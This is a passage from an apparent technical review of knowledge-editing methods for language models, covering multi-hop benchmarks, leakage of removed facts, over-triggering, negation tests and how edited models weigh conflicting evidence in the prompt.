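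Zhong and colleagues corrected the conflicting edits in the sample in September 2024. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team, argue in their audit, *MQuAKE-Remastered*, that multi-hop editing can only advance with reliable evaluations. The conflicts matter most to methods that hold thousands of edits at once, such as a searchable store of notes. Testing one case at a time and resetting the model after each avoids them. Scores on the 3,000 cases from before the correction are therefore hard to compare with later ones, or with each other if the experiments loaded different numbers of edits.

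### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many models answer chained questions better when they write out the intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In the original MQuAKE tests, it raised ROME's score on GPT-J from 7.4% to 19.9%.

The newest detailed results show that this benefit depends on the editor. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that keeps 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in a lookup table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. When a sequence appears in the text, the model retrieves its vectors and adds them to the input of the main network. EngramEdit changes only the entries for sequences that end at the last token of the subject's name. It makes these changes for several phrasings of the fact at once, with a heavier penalty on changes to sequences that are common in other text.

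Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases in batches of 100, so the edits accumulated in one model. They then compared the answers the model gave directly with those it gave after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases answered correctly for five of the eight methods.

| Method | Direct: 2 / 3 / 4 hops | With reasoning: 2 / 3 / 4 hops |
|---|---|---|
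| EngramEdit | 9.5 / 2.8 / 5.5 | 36.9 / 20.1 / 15.1 |
| Plain finetuning | 7.9 / 2.1 / 7.8 | 12.6 / 3.6 / 9.7 |
| UnKE | 4.1 / 4.2 / 6.2 | 5.5 / 4.6 / 9.6 |
| MoEEdit | 3.0 / 2.6 / 3.3 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Finetuning with capped changes | 1.6 / 1.7 / 4.5 | 1.1 / 1.0 / 1.8 |

UnKE and MoEEdit both compute target outputs inside the network, then change the weights to produce them. MoEEdit is a locate-then-edit method for models that route each token through a few of many subnetworks. Cai and colleagues left out AlphaEdit because its update rule doesn't carry over directly to such models.

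EngramEdit has no clear advantage over plain finetuning when the model answers without written reasoning. With written reasoning, it gets about a quarter of all cases right, nearly three times as many as the next best method. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps contain the sequences whose entries the edit changed, so the model uses the new facts one at a time. This explanation fits the account of lookup in the previous section, though they didn't test it by, for example, removing the names from the reasoning.

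A high score on a direct test can be misleading. MoEEdit reached 99.1% efficacy after 2,000 edits on CounterFact, but on MQuAKE it answered fewer than 1% of the chained questions correctly when it reasoned first. Written reasoning also lowered the scores of capped finetuning and of AdaLoRA, another finetuning method, at every length. One possible reason is that thousands of edits damage a model's writing in general, making it harder to finish within 128 tokens and put the answer on a final line in the right format, as scoring requires. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this damage from a failure to use the new facts.

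Longer chains also give the model more chances to go wrong. Guo, Sun and colleagues note in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* that early mistakes in step-by-step methods can carry through to the answer. If a model got each hop right 61% of the time, independently of the others, it would correctly answer about 37% of two-hop questions, 23% of three-hop questions and 14% of four-hop questions. EngramEdit's actual scores are 36.9%, 20.1% and 15.1%. This match doesn't prove that errors are independent, but it means that compounding errors are enough to explain the decline with length. The direct answers show no such pattern, and several methods did better on four hops than on three. Guessable answers could be part of the reason.

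### A note in the prompt, with and without an edit

Putting the new fact in the prompt still has an advantage over editing the weights in a newer model. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode turned off, on 600 questions from 200 MQuAKE cases. The model received the new facts as text notes, as ROME-style weight edits, or as both.

| New facts supplied as | Correct answers | Old answers |
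|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% | 27.5% |
| Weight edit | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Text note | 69.0% | 6.5% |
| Text note and weight edit | 76.8% | 3.2% |

The weight edit alone did hardly better than no edit on the chained questions, although the same kind of edit gave 95.3% correct answers to direct questions on CounterFact. It halved the share of old answers but seldom led to the right new answer. Combining the edit with a note raised the score by 7.8 points over the note alone. The edit may explain part of this gain by weakening the old fact, which then competes less with the note. But old answers fell by only 3.3 points, so the rest of the gain must come from questions that the model had been getting wrong in some other way.

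Zhao and colleagues' full system also adds a vector to the model's activations that makes it more likely to follow the note. The full system scored 76.5% on this test, and the vector made no real difference. The full system's gain over a note alone varied widely between models. It was 33.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36.0 on Phi-4, but a statistically insignificant 1.2 on Qwen3-14B.

Combining a note in the prompt with a weight edit increases errors on questions about other subjects. On CounterFact, with a note about one subject in the prompt, Qwen3-8B wrongly gave the note's answer to 39.2% of questions about neighbouring subjects. Adding the weight edit raised this to 52.7%. Using both to improve answers to chained questions may therefore cause more of these errors elsewhere, unless something else controls when the note and the edit apply.

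EngramEdit's 36.9% and the text note's 69.0% shouldn't be ranked together because they come from different models, numbers of cases and ways of loading the edits. But Zhao and colleagues' experiment uses the same model and questions throughout, and the gap there between a weight edit and a note is very large.

### Questions with several answers

Each step in an MQuAKE chain has one object, but many real relations have several. A film, for example, can have many actors and several locations. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions that involve such lists, or require the model to combine lists or keep only the entries that meet a condition.

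One question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. In the original data, *Christine* was filmed only in Los Angeles and *Pacific Heights* in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the answer is Los Angeles. The edit changes the locations of *Christine* to San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, so the answer becomes San Francisco and Los Angeles. A model that just repeats the edited locations would wrongly include New York, which makes this a good test of whether the model has done more than memorise the edit.

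Cheng and colleagues measure augment accuracy, which is how many of the newly correct answers the model adds (here, San Francisco), and retain accuracy, which is how many of the still-correct answers it keeps (Los Angeles). Overall accuracy is the average of the two. As they describe the measures, neither penalizes a wrong extra answer, so a model that ignored *Pacific Heights* and listed all three cities would get full marks.

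In tests by Cheng and colleagues with one edit at a time, MEMIT scored 22.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, far above the 3.8% for MeLLo, a method from the MQuAKE paper. MeLLo stores new facts as text, splits a question into smaller ones and looks up a stored fact for each. When the researchers examined individual answers, they found that the MEMIT model tended to repeat the new information in response to any related question, whether or not it fitted. They conclude that this overfitting inflated its score.

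MeLLo's plans sometimes left out the comparison when it used its original example prompts, which contain no question about what two lists have in common. MeLLo also needs a capable model. With one edit, it scored 47.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 16.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. *PokeMQA* (2023), another system that breaks questions into parts, had the best score on GPT-4o mini, at 39.5%. Weight editors usually did much worse as the number of edits grew. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT fell from 28.6% with one edit to 2.0% with 3,000, though on Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 19.1% to 17.1%.

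### Can someone rebuild the old fact?

RippleEdits, MQuAKE and COMPKE measure whether an edited model gives the new answers. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests whether the old fact can still be recovered. The second test matters most when an edit is meant to remove something, such as private information or a harmful error.

In their main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The edited model answers "Ilvermorny" when asked directly. But if it still answers that Harry is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, anyone who asks those two questions can work out the original answer.

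To find such routes, Baser and colleagues ask the unedited model to write out its reasoning about a fact. They extract triples from the text and ask the model about those triples in turn. People then remove mistakes and add missing facts. The triples form a network, and every path of up to five steps from Harry Potter to Hogwarts becomes a chain of questions. Their dataset, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains and, unlike MQuAKE, uses a separate question for each step.

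They measure leakage with indirect fact recovery (IFR). Suppose chain i has n<sub>i</sub> steps, and the model gives the original answer at step j with probability p<sub>ij</sub> before the edit and p′<sub>ij</sub> after it. Then

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \dfrac{\prod_j p'_{ij}}{\prod_j p_{ij}}}{\sum_i \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

Each chain contributes to the IFR the fraction of its original strength that remains after the edit, and shorter chains count for more. An IFR of 0 means no chain still leads to the old fact, and an IFR of 1 means the chains are on average as strong as before.

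As an example with invented numbers, suppose the unedited model always gave the original answers. After the edit, it answers "Hogwarts" to the direct question one time in five, so the one-step chain keeps 0.2 of its strength. It always places Harry in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts four times in five, so the two-step chain keeps 0.8. The IFR is (0.2 + 0.8/√2) / (1 + 1/√2), or about 0.45.

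The companion metric, preservation, checks that the edit hasn't damaged the surrounding facts. If E is the set of related facts whose subject is not the edited one, then

$$\text{Preservation} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \frac{p'_t}{p_t}$$

where p<sub>t</sub> and p′<sub>t</sub> are the probabilities of the original answer before and after the edit. Both metrics skip anything that the unedited model never got right.

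Baser and colleagues made the Harry Potter edit in Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and followed 100 chains. Efficacy was perfect, yet 80 of them still led to Hogwarts. The paper reports leakage in "over 80% of samples", but the count is exactly 80. All the chains concern a single edit and they share many links, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests. The paper gives an overall IFR of 0.780, but putting its figures for each length (0.200 for the direct question, then 0.814, 0.736, 0.484 and 0.402 for two to five steps) through the formula gives only about 0.63. Both values mean that much of the old fact remained recoverable.

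The wider results, over 24 direct facts and the chains around them, show less leakage and a clear trade-off between low IFR and high preservation. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had an IFR of 0.509 and a preservation of 0.890, while ROME had a much lower IFR of 0.134 but also a lower preservation of 0.685. An editor can get a good (low) IFR by breaking links in the chains, including links that should stay.

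The two metrics even conflict on the same fact. "Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts" doesn't have Harry as its subject, so keeping it raises preservation, but it also lets the model still infer the old answer. To do well on both, the edit would have to change Harry's house. Whether it should do so depends, as with the tower, on the story behind the edit. If Harry had transferred to Ilvermorny, for example, he would still have been in Gryffindor before.

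The tester asks the questions one by one and combines the answers. A high IFR therefore shows that the model's answers still imply the old fact, but it doesn't show that the model would draw that conclusion itself.

### What a failed chain leaves open

An edited model can get a chained question wrong even if it has learned the new fact. It may not know one of the other links, or it may know every link but fail to combine them, as the unedited GPT-J did on most of MQuAKE. The edit may also have damaged a neighbouring fact that the chain depends on, or the answer key may be wrong.

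Scoring each link separately helps show why a model fails a two-hop question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes such a test for GPT-J, with 240 two-hop questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. Each question comes with a test of the edited link in a new wording and a test of the unedited link on its own. If the model misses the edited link, the edit doesn't carry over to the new wording. If it misses the unedited link, it could only have answered the full question by guessing. The failure lies in combining the links only if the model gets both right and the full question wrong.

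Even then, the edit may not be the cause, because the model might be equally poor at combining two ordinary facts. Testing the unedited model helps to distinguish these explanations. When the edited fact came second in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-J did far worse after editing than it had on the original chains, so a general weakness at combining facts could explain only some of the failures.

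A correct final answer can also mislead, because it may be a guess or the result of a wrong intermediate step. *PokeMQA* proposes hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer in the written reasoning matches the expected chain. The metric works only for models that write their steps in a fixed format, and a model can write correct steps without having relied on them. It also excludes answers reached by a different valid route, such as a well-known fact that links the subject directly to the answer.

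## Does an edited model still read the rest of the question?

An edited model often fails a chained question because it underuses the new fact, but it can also overuse it. In over-triggering, the model answers with the edit target whenever the subject's name appears, whatever the question asks. The MEMIT model in the COMPKE tests behaved similarly, repeating its new information in response to any related question.

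### When the subject's name is enough

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They edited a small GPT-2 model with the ROME method so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit raised the scores of related words too, such as "Vatican". They called these side effects "loud facts".

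CounterFact's neighbour questions miss the problem because they don't mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore created CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each question. For example, the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes before a question about Montesquieu's native language, for which the correct answer is still French.

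The extra sentence distracts the model even without an edit. The unedited GPT-J rated the right answer above the edit target on 83% of the ordinary neighbour questions, but on only 63% when the extra sentence came first. After ROME edits, the figures were 79% and 33%. So ROME lowered the score by 4 percentage points on the old test and by 30 on the new one.

To register changes in words like "Vatican", they also compared the model's probabilities for every possible next token w, before the edit (P) and after it (P′):

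$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

This measure is 0 if the edit changes nothing. For ROME on GPT-J, it was about five times as large when the edited statement came first.

Asking for a different fact about the edited subject is a more direct test, and it needs no extra sentence. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York shouldn't change the model's answer about the tower's colour. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the unedited Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer above the edit target on 92.7% of such questions. The share fell to 29.4% after a ROME edit and 17.4% after a MEMIT edit, although the researchers made only one edit at a time. Scores on ordinary neighbour questions fell by only about 5 points.

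The problem comes partly from attention. The edit changes the vector at the end of the subject's name, and Wang and colleagues found that the last token of the prompt then attends too much to that vector and too little to the other words. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited GPT-J, the probability of the edit target fell by 54% on one of their two tests and by 90% on the other. Penalizing excess attention during editing raised ROME's score on Llama 3 from 29.4% to 47.7%, still far below the unedited model's score.

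### How much extra probability does the edit target get?

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called EVOKE to measure over-triggering. In one example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the edited model answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. A person cannot be the answer to that question, so any increase in the probability of "Steve Jobs" is a sign of over-triggering.

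For a question q with right answer a, old answer a<sub>old</sub> and edit target o\*, EVOKE uses five measures:

- direct probability, P(o\* | q)
- correct answer probability, P(a | q)
- original answer probability, P(a<sub>old</sub> | q)
- the editing overfit score, the share of questions with P(a | q) > P(o\* | q)
- the answer modify score, the share of questions with P(a | q) > P(a<sub>old</sub> | q)

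A high editing overfit score is good, despite the name. The table shows the average probability GPT-J assigns to the edit target on questions where that target is always the wrong answer.

| Question | Unedited | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step question that uses the edited fact | 0.3% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| Another fact about the same subject | 0.6% | 37.5% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
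| The same relation for another subject | 0.3% | 56.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| The same relation for another subject, after the edited statement | 4.6% | 77.4% | 26.1% | 18.3% |

Finetuning ties the edit target to the relation as well as to the subject, so the model tends to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Amazon too. ROME and MEMIT tie the target almost entirely to the subject, as one would expect, since they store it under a key for the subject's name.

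Over-triggering can occur alongside real learning. On the multi-step questions, ROME also raised the average probability of the right answer from 5.2% to 18.0%. But it raised the probability of the edit target far more, and the share of questions on which the right answer was more probable than the edit target fell from 94.2% to 34.9%.

When Zhang and colleagues added more paraphrases of the edit to MEMIT's optimisation, scores on all the over-triggering tests got worse. Adding other facts about the same subject improved the scores, presumably because the optimisation then included examples in which the subject's name should not lead to the edit target.

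### Negated questions

A negated question keeps nearly all the words of the direct question but rules out its answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used negation to test nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. They edited Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in batches of 100, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets: ZsRE, MQuAKE, MCF (a version of CounterFact for large numbers of edits) and WCF (Wiki-CounterFact, another set of false facts).

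They negated the edits as well as the questions, which gives four pairings. The scores below are for AlphaEdit on Llama with MCF. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the edit target exactly.

| Edit | Question | Is "English" consistent with the edit? | Model answers "English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrieux's mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is… | Yes | 95.6% |
| Darrieux's mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not… | No | 73.1% |
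| Darrieux's mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not… | Yes | 96.0% |
| Darrieux's mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is… | No | 83.0% |

Perhaps the strangest result is in the last row, where an edit with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English usually makes the model output that it is.

To summarise the pairings, Liu and colleagues define rectified efficacy as the score when the edit and question match minus the score when they conflict. Write PN for a positive edit with a negated question, and so on. There are four such differences, and their average simplifies to

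$$\text{Rectified efficacy} = \frac{PP + NN}{2} - \frac{PN + NP}{2}$$

For AlphaEdit here, this is 95.8 − 78.05, or about 17.8 points. A model that took full account of "not" would score 100. One that always answered "English" would score 0, but so would one whose edit had failed completely, so the figure needs to be read alongside ordinary efficacy. Some of the paper's averages are also wrong. For one method on Qwen with MQuAKE, the paper reports 20.0, but the four differences average 10.6.

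The paper concludes that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets. Its own results for Llama are more mixed.

| Dataset | Edit target given to plain question, range over nine methods | Edit target given to negated question |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% |
| MCF | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% |
| WCF | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% |

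On WCF, "not" nearly always stopped Llama from giving the edit target. Qwen's results were similar, with the edit target given 2.2% to 14.8% of the time. The paper's text describes wrong answers as more common on WCF than elsewhere, but its table shows the reverse. For every method and dataset reported, both models gave the edit target less often to the negated question than to the plain one, so "not" had some effect, though usually too little.

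WCF is not a clear success, though. By the looser measure that most editing papers use, the edit target was still more probable than the old answer on 76% to 81% of Llama's negated WCF questions. That preference is backwards, because once Darrieux's mother tongue has been edited from French to English, "Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" is false and the same sentence with "French" is true. The model seems to have avoided the edit target mostly by writing something other than either answer, and the paper doesn't explain why this happened only on WCF.

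### Would an unedited model do any better?

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to how these methods work. They compare editing with an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. In both cases, a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output may find a shortcut unrelated to meaning. But they report no scores for unedited models on the negated questions, so their results can't show how much of the failure the edits caused.

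Other work suggests that much of this problem exists before editing. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unedited models on plain and negated versions of the same questions. When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, such as naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Claude Sonnet 5 did this 39.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the editing tests, had the highest rate at 71.1%, and reached 86.5% on questions from RippleEdits.

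AlphaEdit's 73.1% on MCF is slightly above that model's overall 71.1%, and well below its 86.5% on RippleEdits. This comparison shows that a high rate of repeated answers under negation is not evidence of a faulty edit on its own. It doesn't rule out harm from editing, because the two experiments differ in model version, question format and choice of facts.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why unedited models fail. On prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one only 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. Adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right answer in 97.4% of cases, but attention in the model's later layers promoted words that commonly go with "amphibian", such as "frog". Restricting attention in those layers raised accuracy to 67.8%.

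Editing may still make models worse at handling negation. Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model is in an answer, the more often it repeats that answer when the question is negated, and edits produce extreme confidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ROME gave the edit target an average probability of 99.4% in GPT-J. One could measure any added harm by asking the unedited model what Darrieux's mother tongue is not, counting how often it says "French", and comparing that with how often the edited model says "English".

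The evidence against editing is stronger for over-triggering than for negation, because the unedited Llama 3 8B did well on other facts about the subject and its score fell sharply after a single edit.

### True or false?

Liu and colleagues' other test turns the edited fact into a statement and asks the model whether it is true. The right answer is "true", not the edit target, so a model that produces "English" whenever Darrieux's name appears gets it wrong. After MEMIT edits to Qwen on MCF, efficacy was 93.4%, but the model called only 37.3% of the statements true. For Llama, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%.

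The gap is large for most methods, but not all. EMMET, another locate-then-edit method, had an efficacy of 38.2% and a true-or-false accuracy of 74.1% on Qwen with MQuAKE.

The right answer in this test is always "true", so a model that leans towards "false" could score low even after a good edit. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar lean towards "no" in English questions about legal texts. When Llama 3.1 8B chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the second for 479 of 3,394 questions. When Braun asked the same questions as yes-or-no questions about the first label, the model answered "no" 1,391 times. It also answered "no" more often when asked whether it disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite.

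*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". A difference in this bias could explain some of the gap between Qwen and Llama. The paper controls for the bias by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", then taking the lower figure. Using this scoring for edits would mean adding statements that the edit makes false.

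The scoring rule also lowers the results. Liu and colleagues leave out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since the edit didn't change those answers. But they count statements that went from true to false as failures. Suppose a model calls 20 of 100 statements true before editing. After the edit, it still calls 15 of those true and calls the other 5 false, and it now calls 40 of the remaining 80 true. The rule gives 40 out of 85, or 47%. Counting only the 80 statements that the edit needed to change would give 50%, and counting all 100 would give 55%. The effect is modest in this invented example, and it depends on how many statements the model called true before the edit.

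A better-controlled study reaches a similar conclusion about changes in question format. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) edited only facts that the model had got wrong, and reported pre-edit scores for every type of question. They asked rephrased, reversed and multiple-choice questions, as well as questions whose answer was "yes" and questions whose answer was "no", which they scored separately. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped, but the other six methods, including ROME and MEMIT, raised the average score only slightly or lowered it. So an edit's success on its own question often doesn't carry over to other formats, even when the test allows for a bias towards one answer.

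### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues designed Learn the Inference (LTI) to remedy over-triggering. Models use a new fact better when it is in the prompt, so LTI is meant to make the edited model process the fact as if it were there.

For the Microsoft edit, LTI first gives the unedited model the edit's own question with a sentence in front asking it to imagine that Steve Jobs founded the company. It records the vector at the end of the subject's name in a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J) and the model's probabilities for the next token. It then looks for the value v\* that minimises

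$$L = \lambda L_{\text{subject}} + \beta L_{\text{output}} + \alpha L_{\text{target}}$$

The first two terms measure how far the edited model, when run without the added sentence, departs from the recorded vector and probabilities. The third is the usual reward for producing the edit target, and λ, β and α weight the three terms. The output term matters most, because without it ROME with LTI performed about as badly as ROME alone.

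In GPT-J, LTI cut the average probability of the edit target after a ROME edit from 41.0% to 11.1% on multi-step questions, and from 54.2% to 10.2% on other facts about the subject. The success rate on paraphrases fell slightly, from 99.3% to 96.3%.

LTI reduced over-triggering and stopped the model from giving an absurd answer, but it did not make the model better at finding the correct one. The probability of the correct answer fell from 18.0% to 17.2%, and it also fell slightly for MEMIT and for both methods on Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues argue that over-triggering is a key reason why edited models fail multi-step questions, but if it were crowding out the correct answer, reducing it should have made that answer more probable.

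Liu and colleagues included MEMIT with LTI among their nine methods, so its results on negation can be compared directly with those of MEMIT alone. On Llama with MCF, it answered 66.9% of negated questions with the edit target, compared with 69.4% for MEMIT alone, and had the highest rectified efficacy of the nine, at 26.1 points against MEMIT's 22.6. On ZsRE and WCF, its rectified efficacy was slightly lower than MEMIT's. On Qwen with MCF, efficacy fell from 93.4% to 65.0%, and rectified efficacy from 15.9 to 7.0 points. True-or-false accuracy on MCF fell on both models, from 64.6% to 54.4% on Llama and from 37.3% to 28.2% on Qwen. Poorly matched settings may partly explain the declines, because the method was originally tuned on older models and mostly tested one edit at a time.

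A more basic reason is that LTI learns only from the edit's own question, so it has no example of how the model should handle "not". Adding negated questions to the search would be easy but might not help much, because LTI copies the unedited model's behaviour, and that model often ignores the negation too.

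## Does an edited model still respond to evidence in the prompt?

A passage placed before a question can change which answer the model should give, even though the question stays the same. This happens often, because many products search for documents and put them in the prompt, and because users argue with the model's answers. When the added text conflicts with an edit, the edited model's answer depends on whether the edit in its weights or the text in its prompt has more influence.

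### What would a good response be?

Suppose a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a user asks which city the tower is in. The right answer depends on the text before the question in the prompt.

| Text before the question | Example | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | A history of French cheese | "Rome", about as confidently as before |
| Passage for the old answer | A travel guide that puts the tower in Paris | Less confidence in "Rome"; "Paris" if the source is good enough |
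| Passage for the new answer | A Roman newspaper on the queues at the tower | "Rome", more confidently |
| Passage for a third answer | An article that puts the tower in Madrid | Less confidence in "Rome"; "Madrid" if the source is good enough, but not "Paris" |
| Dated later update | A report that the tower moved to Madrid last May | "Madrid" for today, "Rome" for the months before May |
| Fictional or hypothetical frame | A novel in which the tower stands on the Moon | "The Moon" for questions about the novel, "Rome" for all others |

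Hase and colleagues judge edits against a rational Bayesian agent, which gives "good enough" a definite meaning. Such an agent multiplies the odds it held before reading by a measure of how strongly the passage favours one answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{Rome} \mid \text{passage})} = \frac{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{Paris})}{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{Rome})} \times \frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Rome})}$$

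Suppose the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the tower is in Rome rather than Paris, and considers no other city. If the travel guide is 20 times more likely to exist if the tower is in Paris than if it is in Rome, the odds become 99 to 20, and the probability of Paris rises from 1% to about 17%. The agent still answers "Rome". If the guide is 200 times more likely, the probability of Paris rises to about 67%, and the answer changes. A test that records only the final answer would miss the agent's response to the weaker guide.

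The formula doesn't determine what probability the edited model should have assigned to "Rome" initially, so a test still needs control facts for comparison.

### When yielding counts as failure

Much editing research counts any move away from the edit target as a failure. This is reasonable when the prompt contains a distraction. For example, CHED, the benchmark in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), places passages before the question, and closely related words in them draw the model's attention away from the edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) applies the same rule when the user disagrees with the model. In one of its prompts, the user rejects the edit target and asks the model to think again. In another, the user states the old fact, and the prompt then includes a prewritten reply in which the model apologizes and agrees, before repeating the question.

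Neither prompt gives any evidence beyond the user's word, so a model with good grounds for its answer should usually keep it. But a model that ignored every document contradicting the edit would also get a perfect score, so the score can't distinguish well-founded confidence from ignoring evidence.

Research on unedited models counts both following a wrong prompt and ignoring a correct one as errors. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that a model should not always favour either the prompt or its own memory. Its benchmark keeps the question fixed and changes only whether the supplied context is right, missing, wrong or a mixture of right and wrong. One method it tests, AdaCAD, pushes a model harder towards the context the more that context changes its predictions. On questions the model could answer unaided, wrong contexts led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time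 when the model read the context without it. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tests separately whether models accept correction and whether they can be exploited. Only two of its twelve models accepted correction without being exploitable.

Tests of an edited model need a similar pair of scores, one for text that should change its answer and one for text that should not. Both are needed because a model could score well on stability by ignoring the prompt, or score well on following the prompt by accepting every claim in it.

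### Choosing between the old answer and the new

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* varies the passage more systematically than most editing studies. Its main experiments use Llama 3 8B, 1,000 questions from ZsRE, and the editors AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit and UltraEdit convert an edit instruction into a weight change without first locating the fact. Each edit replaces the model's answer with the dataset's. For example, when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the model answered "Aubert", and the edit target was John Russell Hind.

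After the edit, the researchers give the model a multiple-choice question that lists the old answer and the edit target. One version of the test adds a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure". They call this self-assessment. If a model writes the edit target when answering freely but doesn't choose it from the list, they call the result surface compliance.

When the models answered freely, without teacher forcing, efficacy was 78.0% for AlphaEdit, 72.5% for RLEdit and 58.5% for UltraEdit. In the multiple-choice test, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the edit target 79.4% of the time, compared with only 41.9% for RLEdit and 37.3% for UltraEdit, not far above the unedited model's 33.7%. The paper concludes that RLEdit and UltraEdit produced the right words without changing the model's memory. A more cautious reading is that these edits, like many others, didn't carry over to a new question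 format.

Small differences in this test mean little, because the format alone can change the score. Averaged over three wordings, the unedited model chose the edit target about 40% of the time when given two options and about 50% when an "uncertain" option was added. This increase is odd, because an extra option should not make either of the original two more popular.

The researchers then put passages of about 60 words before the question. The unedited model wrote the passages supporting its own old answers, and the researchers kept one only if the model still gave the same answer with the passage in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, wrote the rest. Some of these supported the edit target, some were irrelevant, and some, which the paper calls counter-evidence, supported a third answer, such as the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding for 14 Irene.

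The table shows how often each model chose the edit target after one round of edits.

| Passage before the question | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| For the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| For the edit target | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Irrelevant | 17.6% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| For a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

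The most striking result is for AlphaEdit, where the share of questions on which the edited model chose the edit target fell from 79.4% to 5.9% after a passage supporting the old answer. The edited model's higher starting point doesn't fully explain this fall, because the unedited model still chose the edit target 14.0% of the time after reading the passage. So on at least 8% of the questions, the unedited model kept to the edit target after the passage and the edited model did not. On those questions, the edit made the model easier to persuade away from the answer it was meant to instil.

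The paper describes this sensitivity as a general effect of editing, but in this table it appears clearly only for AlphaEdit. RLEdit and UltraEdit fell to about the same level as the unedited model. The paper also says that a supporting passage moved the edited models more than the unedited one, but in the table the unedited model moved most, by 54.8 percentage points. The claim about supporting passages is based on a separate graph, which the paper describes inconsistently. The caption says the graph covers cases of surface compliance, but an appendix implies that it covers the reverse, cases where the model chose the edit target from the list but didn't write it freely.

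Adding even an irrelevant passage nearly halved the unedited model's score, so the irrelevant passages are a better baseline than the empty prompt. Compared with that baseline, the passage supporting the old answer lowered the unedited model's score by 3.6 points, from 17.6% to 14.0%, and AlphaEdit's by 63.5 points. The contrast between them is larger than when measured from the empty prompt.

Whether such a fall is a fault depends on the quality of the passage, and some passages were poor. The one written to support "Aubert" describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years, so a careful reader would give it little weight. But the model was instructed to use "the given information and your own knowledge", which encourages it to trust what it reads. The test also had no control facts, so it can't show whether the model would have given up ordinary knowledge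 as easily.

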